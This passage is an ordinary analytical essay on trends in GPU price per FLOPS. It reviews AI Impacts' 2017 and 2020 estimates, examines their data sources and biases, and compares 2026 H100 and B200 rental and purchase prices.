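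The choice of machines may also distort the trend. AI Impacts looked at the ten fastest computers of 2017, so an older machine appears only if it was fast enough to stay in the top ten for years. Cheaper machines from 2011 or 2012 that had since dropped out are missing. If some of them cost less per GFLOPS than the older machines that remained, the real improvement was even slower.

### The gap between the 2015 and 2017 estimates

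In 2015, AI Impacts estimated that GPUs cost around $3 per GFLOPS. Its 2017 estimate, $0.03 to $0.3, was 10 to 100 times lower. If the two figures were a trend, price-performance would have grown tenfold every 1.3 to 2.6 years, faster than in any decade of the long-run records. Even at the old pace of a tenfold gain every four years, prices would have fallen by a factor of only about 4.5 between April 2015 and November 2017.

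AI Impacts did not believe such progress was real and wrote that the difference "must be due to error and noise". Because it could not explain all of the difference, it allowed that the new estimate might be the wrong one and extended its overall range for GPUs up to the old figure of $3.

Wikipedia's price list suggests that most of the error was in the 2015 estimate, at least for single precision. It puts the price of a GFLOPS at peak single precision at $0.08 in January 2015, already far below $3, and $0.05 in October 2017.

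The 2015 figure may describe a different quantity. The 2017 table gives $0.3 to $0.8 at double precision, which becomes $0.6 to $1.6 if real programs reach half of peak speed. A few years of slow progress and a professional card instead of a gaming card could account for the remaining difference. This is only a guess, but differences like these could lead two careful people to prices for "a GFLOPS on a GPU" in the same year that differ by a factor of thirty.

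Because of this mismatch, AI Impacts could not measure the growth rate by comparing snapshots. Each snapshot combined different products, precisions and speed tests, and the resulting error was larger than several years of progress. In November 2017, AI Impacts began looking for a series that used one method throughout.

### GPU rents in 2026

AI Impacts' three-year method assumes a constant hourly rent, but GPU rents can change a great deal in three years, and in 2026 they rose. Nebius' *AI Cloud pricing* lists a large cloud provider's on-demand rates, which require no long-term commitment. An H100, the Nvidia chip released in 2022, costs $4.50 an hour, up from $2.95 on the price list Nebius introduced in October 2025.

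| Nvidia GPU | List of October 2025 | Before 1 October 2026 | From 1 October 2026 | Total rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | $2.95 | $3.85 | $4.50 | 53% |
| H200 | $3.50 | $4.50 | $5.40 | 54% |
| B200 | $5.50 | $7.15 | $8.50 | 55% |
| B300 | $6.10 | $7.85 | $9.50 | 56% |

The H100 and H200 belong to Nvidia's Hopper generation, and the B200 and B300 to its successor, Blackwell. The rates in the middle column come from 钛媒体's *GPU租赁最高涨21%，云计算服务提供商Nebius盘前涨超9%*, a Chinese news item from September 2026 on the latest increase. Nebius also removed the cap on its spot prices, which it charges for machines it can take back at short notice. Spot prices are usually much lower than on-demand rates but can now rise above them.

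Few large customers pay list prices. *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), by the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, explains that most GPU rental takes place under private contracts of at least six months, and that advertised rates often change only after contract prices have moved. The firm surveys more than a hundred providers and customers each month, and found that the price of a one-year H100 contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026.

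According to SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, the middle half of one-year contract prices ranged from $2.70 to $3.40 in the first half of 2023. That range fell to $1.45–$1.95 by October 2025, then rose to $2.10–$2.70 by April 2026.

An H100's peak speed doesn't change, so these rents convert directly into a price per FLOPS. From early 2023 to October 2025, the midpoint of the range fell at a rate that would cut it tenfold in ten years. Extending the series to April 2026 lengthens that to 29 years, because rising demand pushed rents up in those last six months.

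Rents also varied with the measure used and the month. *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that in mid-October 2026 an index of completed H100 rentals from specialist cloud companies stood at $2.74 an hour, while the median of 36 advertised rates was $3.53, or 29% higher. On a different index, published by the trading platform Ornn, the rent rose from $2.69 to $3.28 in the month to 7 September (정, 2026, *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*).

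### Renting an H100 compared with buying one

AI Impacts' method works for an H100 as it did for Amazon's CPU in 2017. Renting an H100 from Nebius for three years at $4.50 an hour costs $118,260. Spheron, which rents out GPUs, lists a July 2026 purchase price of $25,000 to $35,000 for one card without a server, and an Amazon on-demand rate of about $6.88 an hour.

The price per GFLOPS depends on the numerical precision. For the version of the H100 used in large servers, Nvidia lists a peak of about 989 TFLOPS at half precision with Tensor Cores, and about 67 TFLOPS at single precision without them.

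| How the user gets an H100 | Cost over three years | Per GFLOPS, half precision with Tensor Cores | Per GFLOPS, single precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying the card | $25,000–35,000 | $0.025–0.035 | $0.37–0.52 |
| Renting at the October index of $2.74 an hour | $72,000 | $0.07 | $1.07 |
| Renting on demand from Nebius at $4.50 | $118,000 | $0.12 | $1.77 |
| Renting on demand from Amazon at $6.88 | $181,000 | $0.18 | $2.70 |

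The purchase figures may be too low, because H100s sold as single cards are usually a version with about three-quarters of this peak speed. Correcting for that would raise the figures by about 30%.

Renting from Nebius for three years costs 3.4 to 4.7 times as much as buying the card, and renting at the index price costs 2.1 to 2.9 times as much. Both ranges are near the factor of three for Amazon's CPU. Electricity explains little of the difference. An H100 draws up to 700 watts. At the $0.05 per kilowatt-hour that AI Impacts assumed, that comes to about $920 over three years, or around 3% of the card's price. The rent mainly has to pay for the server, the network, the building, staff, hours without a customer, interest and profit.

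For Amazon, AI Impacts used a three-year rate paid in advance, which is lower than an on-demand rate. Ornn Data's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* (2026) estimates a comparable discount for the H100, with the hourly price of a three-year contract at 68% of the one-month price in August 2026. Ornn warns that nobody has offered to trade at the estimated price. The same discount from $2.74 an hour would lower three years' rent to about $49,000, or 1.4 to 2 times the price of the card.

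The three-year lifetime that AI Impacts assumed now looks too short. H100s still rent for high prices four years after their release, and Ornn publishes prices for five-year contracts on the previous generation, the A100. Those contracts would end when the A100 design is more than eleven years old. A $30,000 card costs $1.14 an hour over three years but $0.68 over five. A longer lifetime makes buying cheaper compared with renting, as long as the owner has work for the card.

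The choice of precision can also greatly distort a comparison with 2017. At half precision, buying an H100 costs about $0.03 per GFLOPS, the same as AI Impacts' lowest GPU price nine years earlier. At single precision, it costs more than ten times as much per GFLOPS. Neither comparison measures the progress of GPUs, because the products are too different. The H100 is a datacentre chip that Nvidia designed for half precision and below, while AI Impacts' cheapest products were consumer graphics cards.

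The 2018 TPU is a closer match for today's rented GPUs, since both prices are on-demand rents and both speeds are peak speeds for 16-bit numbers. A B200 has a half-precision peak of about 2,250 TFLOPS, so renting one for three years at Nebius's $8.50 an hour costs $0.10 per GFLOPS. The TPU cost $0.95 per GFLOPS in February 2018, so computing power per dollar has grown at a rate of tenfold every 8.8 years. At the $5.50 an hour that Nebius charged in October 2025, the result would have been tenfold every 6.5 years. Two prices from different companies cannot establish a trend, but the difference shows how strongly the 2026 price increases affect any growth rate based on rents.

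### Why rents rose while chips improved

Newer chips can offer more FLOPS per dollar than older ones at every date while the price of all of them rises. Nebius's rates for an hour of one PFLOPS (a million GFLOPS) at peak half precision show both effects:

| | October 2025 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | $2.98 | $4.55 |
| B200 | $2.44 | $3.78 |

In each year the B200 is 17 or 18% cheaper per FLOPS than the H100. But a customer who rented an H100 in 2025 and moved to a B200 in 2026 still pays 27% more per FLOPS, because the general rise in rents was larger than the saving from the better chip.

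Rents depend on demand for computing and the number of chips already installed. If B200s were easy to get, renting an H100 could not cost much more per FLOPS than renting a B200. At Nebius's current B200 rate, an H100 with the same price per FLOPS would rent for $3.74 an hour. According to SemiAnalysis, before late 2025 most people in the industry expected competition from new Blackwell chips, such as the B200, to lower rents for Hopper chips, such as the H100.

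Demand grew faster than the supply of new chips. SemiAnalysis attributes the growth to coding agents, image and video generators, and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. By March 2026, customers could hardly find an H100, H200 or B200 for any length of contract, and buyers had booked all the capacity due to open before August or September. Some paid Amazon's spot price of $14 an hour for a B200. Customers who could not get the B200 or another Blackwell chip bid for older ones, and AI companies renewed their H100 contracts instead of returning the chips to the market.

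Building more capacity also became more expensive. Contract prices for two common types of memory chip were on course to reach four and five times their level a year earlier. Server makers raised their prices by more than their costs had risen, and some cloud companies delayed or cancelled new installations. A chip's launch price or the price of a single card doesn't include these increases, because they are in the rest of the server.

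The A100 is further evidence that demand drove the increase. Between March and September 2026, spot rents rose by 20% and the share of capacity in use went from 74% to 90%, according to Ornn Data. Rents rose even though the capacity that providers listed for rent grew by 13%, which on its own should have lowered the price.

Peak FLOPS also doesn't measure everything customers pay for. A chip running a language model that generates one token (a word or part of a word) at a time spends much of its time fetching parameters from memory, so more arithmetic units may not make it much faster. Ornn calculated what it cost in September to generate a million tokens with gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that uses only a small part of its parameters for each token. On fully used chips, the cost was $0.12 on an A100, $0.15 on a B200 and $0.27 on an H100, although the A100 has only about a third of the H100's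 peak speed. The A100 and H100 results come from different software setups, which may explain some of the gap. For a model that uses all its parameters for each token, the B200 was cheapest, at $0.16 against $0.26 for the H100.

Reports about the rental market conflicted late in the year. 东方财富网's *直击英伟达财报电话会 Token降价、旧芯片涨租* (2026) reports that Nvidia was already shipping Vera Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, in volume at the time of its 17 November earnings call. On that call, its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, described customers who had renewed long leases on the older Hopper chips at up to twice the original price. But The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden excess of supply in the weeks before its publication.

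In the week to 28 November, the hourly rent for a B300 fell 5.7% to $10.85, while the rent for an H100 rose to $2.95 and for a B200 to $9.52, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). At those prices a B200 costs about 40% more per peak FLOPS than an H100, whereas on Nebius's price list the B200 is cheaper by that measure.

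## The 2017 estimate of a tenfold gain every 10 to 16 years

For its November 2017 study, AI Impacts looked for large public datasets that listed each machine's speed, initial price and release date, preferably with speeds measured by LINPACK or a similar test. It settled on two imperfect datasets, both covering graphics cards, the cheapest hardware per FLOPS. The first combined launch prices and peak speeds from Wikipedia, and showed computing power per dollar growing tenfold every 10 to 16 years. The second came from old versions of PassMark's list of best-value GPUs, and showed tenfold growth every 12 years.

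AI Impacts did not use cloud rents, reasoning that hardware prices might have little influence on them. One of these rents had fallen faster than the 2017 estimate would suggest. Amazon's c4.8xlarge cost $1.17 an hour in about April 2015 and $0.621 on the same terms in October 2017, a rate equivalent to a tenfold fall in about nine years. The machine kept the same name, so much of the fall may be a discount on ageing hardware.

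### Launch prices from Wikipedia

The Wikipedia data covers Nvidia GPUs, AMD GPUs and Intel's Xeon Phi processors. AI Impacts filled in some dates and prices from other sources and dropped the many machines that had no price. Dropping them affects the frontier only if any of them offered some of the most computing power per dollar of their time. The speeds appeared to be peak speeds and the prices launch prices, but AI Impacts checked only a few entries.

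AI Impacts plotted single-precision FLOPS per dollar against release date and read the rate off the chart by eye, without fitting a line. The gain looked like something between half an order of magnitude in eight years and a full order of magnitude in ten:

- 8 years / 0.5 orders of magnitude = 16 years per tenfold gain
- 10 years / 1 order of magnitude = 10 years per tenfold gain

A tenfold gain every 10 to 16 years is growth of 15% to 26% a year. AI Impacts judged this range from a chart, so it gave no probability that the range contains the true rate. In its March 2020 follow-up, AI Impacts estimated 17 years for single precision, just outside the range.

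The two readings start from different dates. If both were exactly right, price-performance rose by half an order of magnitude between 2007 and 2009, matching the old pace of a tenfold gain every four years, and by only another half over the next eight years. The slowdown would then have begun in about 2009, within the period on the chart. AI Impacts probably meant the readings as high and low estimates of one steady trend, and the difference between them is too small to judge by eye.

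The best price improves in steps, which adds to the uncertainty. By November 2017 it had not improved for almost a year. AI Impacts did not take this as a sign of slowing, because the chart contained similar pauses in earlier years. But a pause at the end of the data changes the calculated rate. Suppose the true pace is a tenfold gain every 12 years. An analyst who measures eight years of data ending in a one-year pause would find only seven years' worth of progress, and would calculate a tenfold gain every 13.7 years.

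### Archived value lists from PassMark

PassMark collects results from people who run its test program on their own computers. PassMark's *Price Performance* (2024) says the site ranks video cards by value, which it calculates by dividing each card's G3D Mark, a score for 3D graphics, by the lowest price from affiliated retailers. In 2017, AI Impacts staff could not tell where the prices came from.

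AI Impacts retrieved old versions of PassMark's page from the Internet Archive, each listing the 50 best-value GPUs. The prices are from the day each copy was archived, so a 2013 list could include a 2010 card at its reduced price. The PassMark series therefore uses market prices, unlike the Wikipedia series, which uses launch prices.

Such a list might fill up with old cards that are very cheap but too slow to be useful. AI Impacts thought this unlikely, since people evidently found the ranking worth consulting. PassMark's *Video Card List* (2017), a copy from 3 October of that year, supports this view. Among the 222 fastest cards, these five had the highest scores per dollar:

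| Card | Released | G3D Mark | Price | Score per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeForce GTX 480 | 2010 | 4,354 | $71.99* | 60.5 |
| GeForce GTX 950 | 2015 | 5,196 | $109.99 | 47.2 |
| GeForce GTX 570 | 2010 | 4,416 | $99.99* | 44.2 |
| Radeon RX 460 | 2016 | 4,322 | $99.99 | 43.2 |
| Radeon RX 560 | 2017 | 4,744 | $109.99 | 43.1 |

All five score at least about a third as high as the fastest card, the $1,200 Titan Xp, which gets only 11.2 points per dollar. They are budget cards, so a buyer with a large computation would need many of them, and computers to put them in.

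An asterisk marks the last price PassMark recorded, which may be long out of date. The card with the highest score per dollar in the table is seven years old and has such a price. Without the two old prices, the highest score per dollar falls by 22%, more than a year of progress at the pace AI Impacts found, while the third-highest falls by only 2%.

AI Impacts avoided this problem by using the 95th percentile of each list, which is roughly the third-best card in a list of 50. The archived pages may have left out cards that were no longer on sale, as one of the two charts on PassMark's 2024 page does, but mistakes in current prices would still have affected the top entry most. AI Impacts had another reason to be cautious, because the highest values in PassMark's CPU lists dropped abruptly at one point, apparently due to a change in the site's benchmark.

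An exponential trend fit the 95th percentile well, with a doubling time of 3.7 years. A tenfold gain takes about 3.32 doublings, or 12.3 years, which AI Impacts rounded to 12. If the score per dollar at one end of this roughly six-year series were off by up to a factor of 1.2, the time per tenfold gain calculated from the two ends could be anywhere from 10.6 to 14.7 years.

PassMark's score can also differ greatly from peak FLOPS. The Radeon R9 295X2, the card behind Wikipedia's very low GFLOPS price for January 2015, contains two R9 290X chips. Its peak speed is about twice that of the R9 290X, but it scored 7,503 on PassMark's test against the R9 290X's 7,345. The test evidently barely used the second chip. At Wikipedia's price of $903, the card would have scored 8.3 points per dollar, far below the cards in the table.

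The two datasets measure speed and price very differently, so their similar rates support each other better than rates from two sets of launch prices would. This support is limited because both datasets consist mainly of consumer graphics cards from the same two makers, and another estimate could easily fall within a range as wide as 10 to 16 years.

### Why AI Impacts set double precision aside

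AI Impacts also collected double-precision speeds for the machines in the Wikipedia data. Double-precision FLOPS per dollar had not improved in five years and had become markedly worse. Many of the processors reportedly could not do double-precision arithmetic at all, or did it up to 32 times more slowly than single precision. AI Impacts guessed that manufacturers were giving up double-precision speed in favour of single precision, and disregarded the double-precision data.

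Nvidia's consumer cards fit this explanation. *Maxwell further lowers double precision performance for GeForce GPUs* (2014), a blog post, lists the ratio of double- to single-precision speed by generation. The ratio was 1/8 on the best cards of the Fermi generation, which began in 2010, and 1/12 on the others. It fell to 1/24 with the next generation, Kepler, and to 1/32 with the first Maxwell cards in 2014.

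For the best cards, the ratio of double-precision to single-precision performance fell by a factor of four in four years. If single-precision FLOPS per dollar grew tenfold every 12 years, they rose by a factor of 2.2 in that time, so double-precision FLOPS per dollar would have fallen by almost half even though the chips were improving.

The blog post attributes the cuts to Nvidia's wish to sell more of its professional Tesla cards. Mohammed, in *Explaining FP64 performance on GPUs*, compares three Nvidia cards with the same Kepler chip and the same number of cores. Dividing their speeds by their launch prices gives these results:

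| Card | Launch price | Single precision, GFLOPS per dollar | Double precision, GFLOPS per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTX 780 Ti | $699 | 7.3 | 0.30 |
| GTX Titan Black | $999 | 5.1 | 1.4 |
| Tesla K40c | about $5,500 | 0.8 | 0.26 |

Nvidia limited the GTX 780 Ti's double-precision speed to 1/24 of its single-precision speed. Owners of the Titan Black could raise the ratio to 1/3 with a driver setting, though this somewhat reduced single-precision speed. The Titan Black therefore provided almost five times as much double-precision speed per dollar as the 780 Ti. A trend in double-precision speed per dollar reflects how Nvidia divided its customers into gamers and scientists at least as much as progress in making chips. AMD was less restrictive. According to Mohammed, most of its cards ran double precision at between 1/8 and 1/3 of single-precision speed.

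Later data on Nvidia's datacentre GPUs also supports AI Impacts' guess. Del Sozzo and colleagues separate chips with many double-precision units from chips with few. Double-precision speed per chip grew by 40% a year in the first group and 20% in the second, compared with 51% for single precision. In the chips with few units, double-precision speed per dollar grew by only 4.9% a year, a rate at which a tenfold gain would take almost fifty years. Double-precision speed in Nvidia's top chips peaked in 2022 and then declined, as the company used the chip space for the lower precisions that AI needs.

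Excluding the data was therefore reasonable for a study concerned with AI. AI Impacts made this decision after seeing the results, which can be a way of keeping only the convenient ones. In this case, the exclusion made the slowdown look smaller, because the removed series showed the least progress.

Part of the gain in single precision may come from chip area that makers took from double precision, a shift they can make only once. Chip area used for Tensor Cores, meanwhile, doesn't speed up ordinary single-precision arithmetic, so from 2017 on a single-precision series could understate progress for neural networks, much as a double-precision series had understated it for games.

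### Errors that look believable

The staff had trouble finding reliable figures for both computing power and price. Some sources reported "FLOPS" without explaining how they were measured. Twice, supposedly the same benchmark gave substantially different results for the same machine at different times, apparently after an update. The staff could not easily find launch prices for many machines, and shop prices varied by seller and by day.

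AI Impacts also warned that its staff had looked for errors only when a calculation gave an unbelievable result. The errors that remain therefore probably lean towards what the staff expected.

This could distort a growth rate. Suppose the true gain over six years is half an order of magnitude, or a tenfold gain every 12 years, but the analyst expects one every four. An error that lowers the measured gain to 0.2 orders of magnitude implies a tenfold gain every 30 years, which looks absurd, so the analyst finds and corrects it. An equally large error in the other direction raises the measured gain to 0.8 orders of magnitude, which implies a tenfold gain every 7.5 years. The analyst leaves that error uncorrected because the result is closer to what they expected.

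The direction of this bias is unclear. If the staff expected the four-year pace to continue, the bias would have hidden part of the slowdown, and the true rate would be slower than they found. But they may also have found a slowdown believable. They noted on their page that the trend must end at some time and that similar trends, such as the one in processor clock speed, reportedly already had. They had also dismissed the apparent fall in GPU prices between their 2015 and 2017 estimates as too fast to be real.

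The only good remedy AI Impacts knew of was to invite others to look for errors. Some sciences use blind analysis, in which analysts cannot see which answer the data support until they have finished. *Why are we not evaluating multiple competing hypotheses in ecology and evolution?* reports that physicists in some areas have used it since the 1990s and regard it as the only way to get trustworthy results.

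*Data blinding for the nEDM experiment at PSI* describes the use of blinding in a search for a tiny separation of electric charge inside the neutron. The physicists added a false signal to their data and removed it at the end, which protected them from unconscious bias and let them check for sign errors. In earlier experiments the result had always been indistinguishable from zero, so a wrong sign would have gone unnoticed.

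Blinding is harder with public prices because anyone can look up the original. Checking a random sample of entries against their sources before calculating any rate would be a workable substitute. The share of errors in the sample could be used to estimate the share in the rest, whether those errors raised or lowered the result.

### No slowing between 2011 and 2017

Progress was slow throughout 2011 to 2017 in both datasets, with no sign of slowing further during that period. The slowdown appears only in comparison with older records. A tenfold gain every 12 years is three times slower than the recent decades' rate of one every four years, but only about one and a half times slower than the long-run rate for FLOPS.

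Errors in the GPU data are unlikely to explain the whole gap from the earlier pace of a tenfold gain every four years. At that pace, price-performance would have risen 32-fold in six years, compared with 3.2-fold at a tenfold gain every 12 years. Errors could have hidden the faster trend only if they had grown to a factor of ten in both datasets. The slow rate is therefore fairly secure for graphics cards. However, the older records may not have measured the same thing, and AI Impacts acknowledged that differences in the measures might explain the gap. For example, Wikipedia's list of the cheapest GFLOPS showed fast progress until 2015, when the GPU data had already shown slow progress for several years.

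Six years is also too short to rule out a gradual slowdown. If the pace had slowed halfway through from a tenfold gain every nine years to one every 16, price-performance would have risen by a factor of 2.2 in the first three years and 1.5 in the last three. Year-long pauses and pricing errors could easily hide that difference.

### Grace's summary and a puzzle about price levels

In her blog post of 26 November 2017, Grace wrote that on the new measures the price of computing was taking "more like twelve" years to fall tenfold, instead of four. She wrote that the difference could come from the measures but thought it probably did not. She called the conclusion tentative because the numbers still contained several confusions.

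One of these concerned the level of prices. Although progress looked slower, computing in 2017 was often much cheaper than past trends had predicted, and sometimes more expensive. Grace did not specify which records she had extrapolated, but three earlier prices reproduce the puzzle. The first uses Muehlhauser and Rieber's figure of about 630 MIPS per dollar for 2014, converted at Nordhaus's two to three MIPS per MFLOPS:

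| Starting point | Price per GFLOPS then | Predicted for November 2017 at the four-year pace |
|---|---|---|
| CPUs in mid-2014, Muehlhauser and Rieber | $3.20–4.80 | $0.42–0.63 |
| GPUs in April 2015, AI Impacts | $3 | $0.67 |
| Cheapest system in January 2015, Wikipedia | $0.08 | $0.016 |

The lowest GPU price AI Impacts found in 2017 was $0.03 per GFLOPS. That is 14 to 22 times lower than the first two predictions and almost twice the third.

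Grace suggested several explanations: poor conversions between different measures of speed, disagreement among the older records, errors nobody had caught, or a burst of faster growth that none of the data covered. Disagreement among the records clearly contributes, since two starting prices from early 2015 differ by a factor of almost 40.

The change from CPUs to GPUs may explain much of the rest. The prediction from Muehlhauser and Rieber's CPU data is close to the $0.71 per GFLOPS that AI Impacts found for CPUs in 2017. A buyer who moved from CPUs to GPUs would have gained a large one-time improvement, which would be the burst of growth that Grace suspected and would not appear in a record of either CPUs or GPUs alone.

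The size of this gain depends on how much of a GPU's peak speed real programs achieve. In the worst case AI Impacts considered, programs reach only a tenth of the peak. A GFLOPS on the cheapest GPU would then have cost $0.30, which is less than half the price on a CPU but no longer far below what the CPU trend predicted.

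## The 2020 study of GPU prices at launch, in shops and by numeric precision

In March 2020 AI Impacts published a larger study of GPU prices, *2019 recent trends in GPU price per FLOPS*, with data up to January 2020. Asya Bergal, its primary author, estimated separate trends for launch prices and market prices. She also separated three measures of speed: single precision, half precision, and half-precision multiply-adds, which include Tensor Core operations. AI Impacts reports these results, in years per tenfold gain:

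| Measure of speed | Launch prices | Market prices | 95% interval for market prices | Market prices to December 2016 only | Overall estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single precision | 12.5 (from November 2007) | 17 (from March 2011) | 16.3–18.1 | 16 | 17 |
| Half precision | 8 (from September 2014) | 10 (from January 2015) | 8.8–11 | 8 | 10 |
| Half-precision multiply-add | 4 (from September 2014) | 4.5 (from January 2015) | 4–5.2 | none | 5 |

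The study's overall estimates are its market-price results, with 4.5 years rounded up to 5. The multiply-add rate is close to the four-year pace of the older records, while the single-precision rate is about a quarter of that pace.

### Launch prices

AI Impacts collected GPUs from Wikipedia's lists and from web searches for "popular GPUs" and "popular deep learning GPUs". It used their peak speeds and converted all prices to 2019 dollars with the US consumer price index. Inflation averaged about 1.7% a year over the period, so prices in unadjusted dollars would have taken almost 14 years to fall tenfold, instead of 12.5.

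AI Impacts tracked the cheapest hardware with a running minimum, the lowest launch price per FLOPS up to each date, taken at ten-day intervals. This series is unreliable at its start, when the list contains few cards. AI Impacts left out the first point, from 2007, because it suspected that the data lacked a cheaper GPU from that time. Including the point would have started the line too high and made the fall look faster.

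From November 2007 to January 2020, the lowest price of single-precision computing fell by about 17% a year. It did not fall after 2017, and no GPU cost less than the $0.03 per GFLOPS that AI Impacts had found in its previous study. AI Impacts did not conclude that progress had slowed further, because the lowest launch price had also not fallen between early 2009 and 2011.

AI Impacts tested the $0.03 figure by offering $20 to anyone in a Facebook group of about 750 people who could name a cheaper GPU. Nobody had claimed the money after two months. The reward was small, but a claim would have been easy to prove with a card's specification and price. The offer tested only the latest price, but the growth rate depends just as much on the early ones. If the list omits a cheaper card from 2008, prices fell more slowly than calculated.

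### Market prices

AI Impacts preferred market prices because some popular GPUs are older cards that have become cheaper. Reddit users, for example, were still recommending the GTX 1060, a 2016 card, for deep learning.

AI Impacts took those prices from PassMark, whose page for each card includes a price history. The data contains 38,138 prices for 352 GPUs between 2011 and early 2020. AI Impacts combined them with peak speeds from TechPowerUp, a hardware database. When a PassMark name covered two different cards, AI Impacts assumed it meant the slower or earlier one. None of these cards was among the cheapest, so the assumption probably had little effect.

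Some cards appeared briefly at very low prices. Spot checks suggested that sellers had only one or a few of them, too few to matter for AI progress. AI Impacts dealt with this in three steps:

1. It divided the data into ten-day periods and removed the cheapest 5% of prices per FLOPS in each.
2. It took the lowest price that remained in each period.
3. It fitted an exponential trend to these minimums.

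Each period has about 118 prices on average, so the filter removes about six. For half precision, where prices were scarcer, AI Impacts used 30-day periods.

A straight line through the unlogged prices also fit the single-precision data relatively well. AI Impacts chose the exponential because computing had followed one in the past. Over nine years of slow change, the two curves are too similar to choose between from the data alone.

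The 17-year result is well above the 12 years that AI Impacts calculated from PassMark's value lists in 2017, although the prices came from the same site. Later price rises explain little of the difference, because the new data up to 2016 still gives 16 years. Inflation doesn't explain it either, because using unadjusted dollars would raise the 17 years to about 19. A likelier cause is the measure of speed. The 2017 calculation used PassMark's 3D graphics score, while the 2020 study used peak FLOPS. Over six years, the 12-year rate gives a 3.2-fold gain in score per dollar, and the 16-year rate gives a 2.4-fold gain in peak FLOPS per dollar. Newer cards may have made better use of their peak speed, in which case a trend based on peak speed understates progress.

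The 95% interval of 16.3 to 18.1 years is narrower than the real uncertainty. AI Impacts calculated it with a bootstrap, which in its usual form resamples individual points as if they were independent. But the same card can remain the cheapest for months, so the roughly 320 ten-day minimums amount to far fewer independent observations. The interval also doesn't account for the choice between launch and market prices, which changes the estimate by several years.

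### The gap between 12.5 and 17 years

The launch-price series starts more than three years before the market-price series. When AI Impacts restricted the launch prices to 2011–2019, a tenfold fall took 13.5 years instead of 12.5. The different start dates therefore explain only about a quarter of the gap.

Most of the rest may come from a discount at the start of the market-price series. In early 2011, the lowest launch price was about $0.135 per GFLOPS, but the lowest market price was about $0.10. (These are converted from AI Impacts' figures, which are labelled as dollars per FLOPS but must be per million FLOPS, or a $185 graphics card would do fewer than two million operations a second.) The market figure is for the Radeon HD 5850, which launched at $259 and sold for $184.90 in March 2011. AI Impacts confirmed that the card's price had dropped quickly and then stayed below $200, so the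 discount was not momentary.

These starting prices are enough to reproduce both rates, if the best price in January 2020 was about $0.03 in shops as well as at launch:

| | Early 2011 | January 2020 | Fall, orders of magnitude | Years per tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch prices | $0.135 | $0.03 | 0.65 | 13.5 |
| Market prices | $0.10 | $0.03 | 0.52 | 16.9 |

The end price for shops is an assumption, and a fitted line also depends on all the points between the ends. Still, the match suggests that buyers who waited could pay about a quarter less than the best launch price in 2011 but no longer had that advantage by 2020.

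The 17-year figure is probably a fair description of what buyers experienced between 2011 and 2020, as AI Impacts intended. But 13.5 years may be a better starting point for forecasting the following decade, because it leaves out the loss of the discount, which can happen only once.

### The price rise of 2017

One reason for the missing discount is cryptocurrency mining. Miners run calculations for a currency's network and receive new coins in return, and GPUs were good at the calculations for Ether, Ethereum's currency. AI Impacts found that the market price per FLOPS rose in 2017 and attributed the rise to miners.

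To check whether cryptocurrency mining had distorted its results, AI Impacts recalculated the trend with data up to December 2016. That cut-off suits Nvidia's cards because, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of NVIDIA Corporation* (2022), mining did not meaningfully affect demand for the company's GPUs before the fiscal year that began in early 2017. The price of ether then rose from under $10 to nearly $800 within a year.

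It suits AMD's cards less well. Miners of another currency, Litecoin, bought up AMD's cards in late 2013. Gamers Nexus' *Video Card Prices Could Normalize as Cryptocurrencies Crash* (2013) reports that a Radeon 7850 went from $90 to $180 in a week or two. The faster R9 290X, which had launched at $550, was selling for over $700 in early 2014, according to Digital Trends' *AMD says recent graphics card shortage, price hikes*. AMD blamed mining and the closure of factories over the Chinese New Year.

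This earlier episode probably didn't distort the estimate much, because it came almost exactly in the middle of the period from March 2011 to December 2016. A temporary rise in the middle of a series lifts the whole fitted line but hardly changes its slope. The rise of 2017 and 2018 came in the last third of the full series, where it pulls up the later end of the line and makes the fall look slower.

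The size of this effect depends on which prices rose. PC Gamer's *Even without price gouging, most Nvidia graphics cards cost more now* (2018) reports that resellers briefly asked over $700 for a GTX 1060 released at $200. Amazon's own prices rose much less, from $130 to $150 for one version of the GTX 1050, though its stock often ran out. If every price had doubled for a year around January 2018, a true trend of 16 years per tenfold gain would have looked like about 20. A 20% rise for a year would have made it look like 17, the figure AI Impacts found.

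Mining demand can raise prices most for the cards that offer the best value. Wilson (2022), in *GPU Prices and Cryptocurrency Returns*, compared daily prices of four Nvidia cards with the price of Ether in the summer of 2021. Only the prices of the two cards with the lowest price per unit of mining speed followed Ether significantly, rising about 0.2% when Ether rose 1%. Miners want cheap computing, as AI Impacts did, so they bid up some of the cards that a price-performance frontier depends on. The overlap is only partial because mining speed and peak FLOPS are different measures.

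After the boom, GPU prices fell but did not return to the makers' recommended prices, according to a later AI Impacts page (2023). This would explain why the 2011 discount was missing in January 2020. The same page describes a larger boom in 2021, when GPUs sold for up to four times the recommended price, and a return to recommended prices in 2022. A series of market prices that ended in 2021 would have shown an even longer time per tenfold gain, even with the same chips.

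### An error in the half-precision check

For half precision, AI Impacts writes that prices fell by around 14% a year in 2015 and 2016, and that this rate would give a tenfold fall in about eight years. The two figures contradict each other:

- A 14% yearly fall gives 2.303 / −ln(0.86) = 15.3 years.
- A tenfold fall in eight years needs a yearly fall of 25%.

The results table repeats the eight years. One of the two numbers must be wrong, but the text does not make clear which.

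The main half-precision estimate of ten years does not depend on this calculation. AI Impacts fitted it to all the data from 2015 to 2020, and it matches the yearly fall of 21%. The percentages and years for the other trends also match, apart from rounding.

The error does affect the claim that mining had not distorted the half-precision trend. If eight years is correct, prices fell slightly faster before the boom than over the whole period, as one would expect. If 14% is correct, a tenfold gain took 15 years before the boom and would have had to take only about eight years from 2017 on to produce the overall rate. The price of half-precision computing would then have fallen fastest while miners were pushing prices up.

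Neither version is strong evidence, because two years is too short a period. The two rates imply total price changes that differ by only about 30%, and a single good offer at the start or end of the period could produce that difference. The single-precision check may also cover too short a period. AI Impacts describes it as covering 2011 to 2016, but the spreadsheet label it cites for the calculation is "2015 to 2016".

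### Why lower precision improved faster

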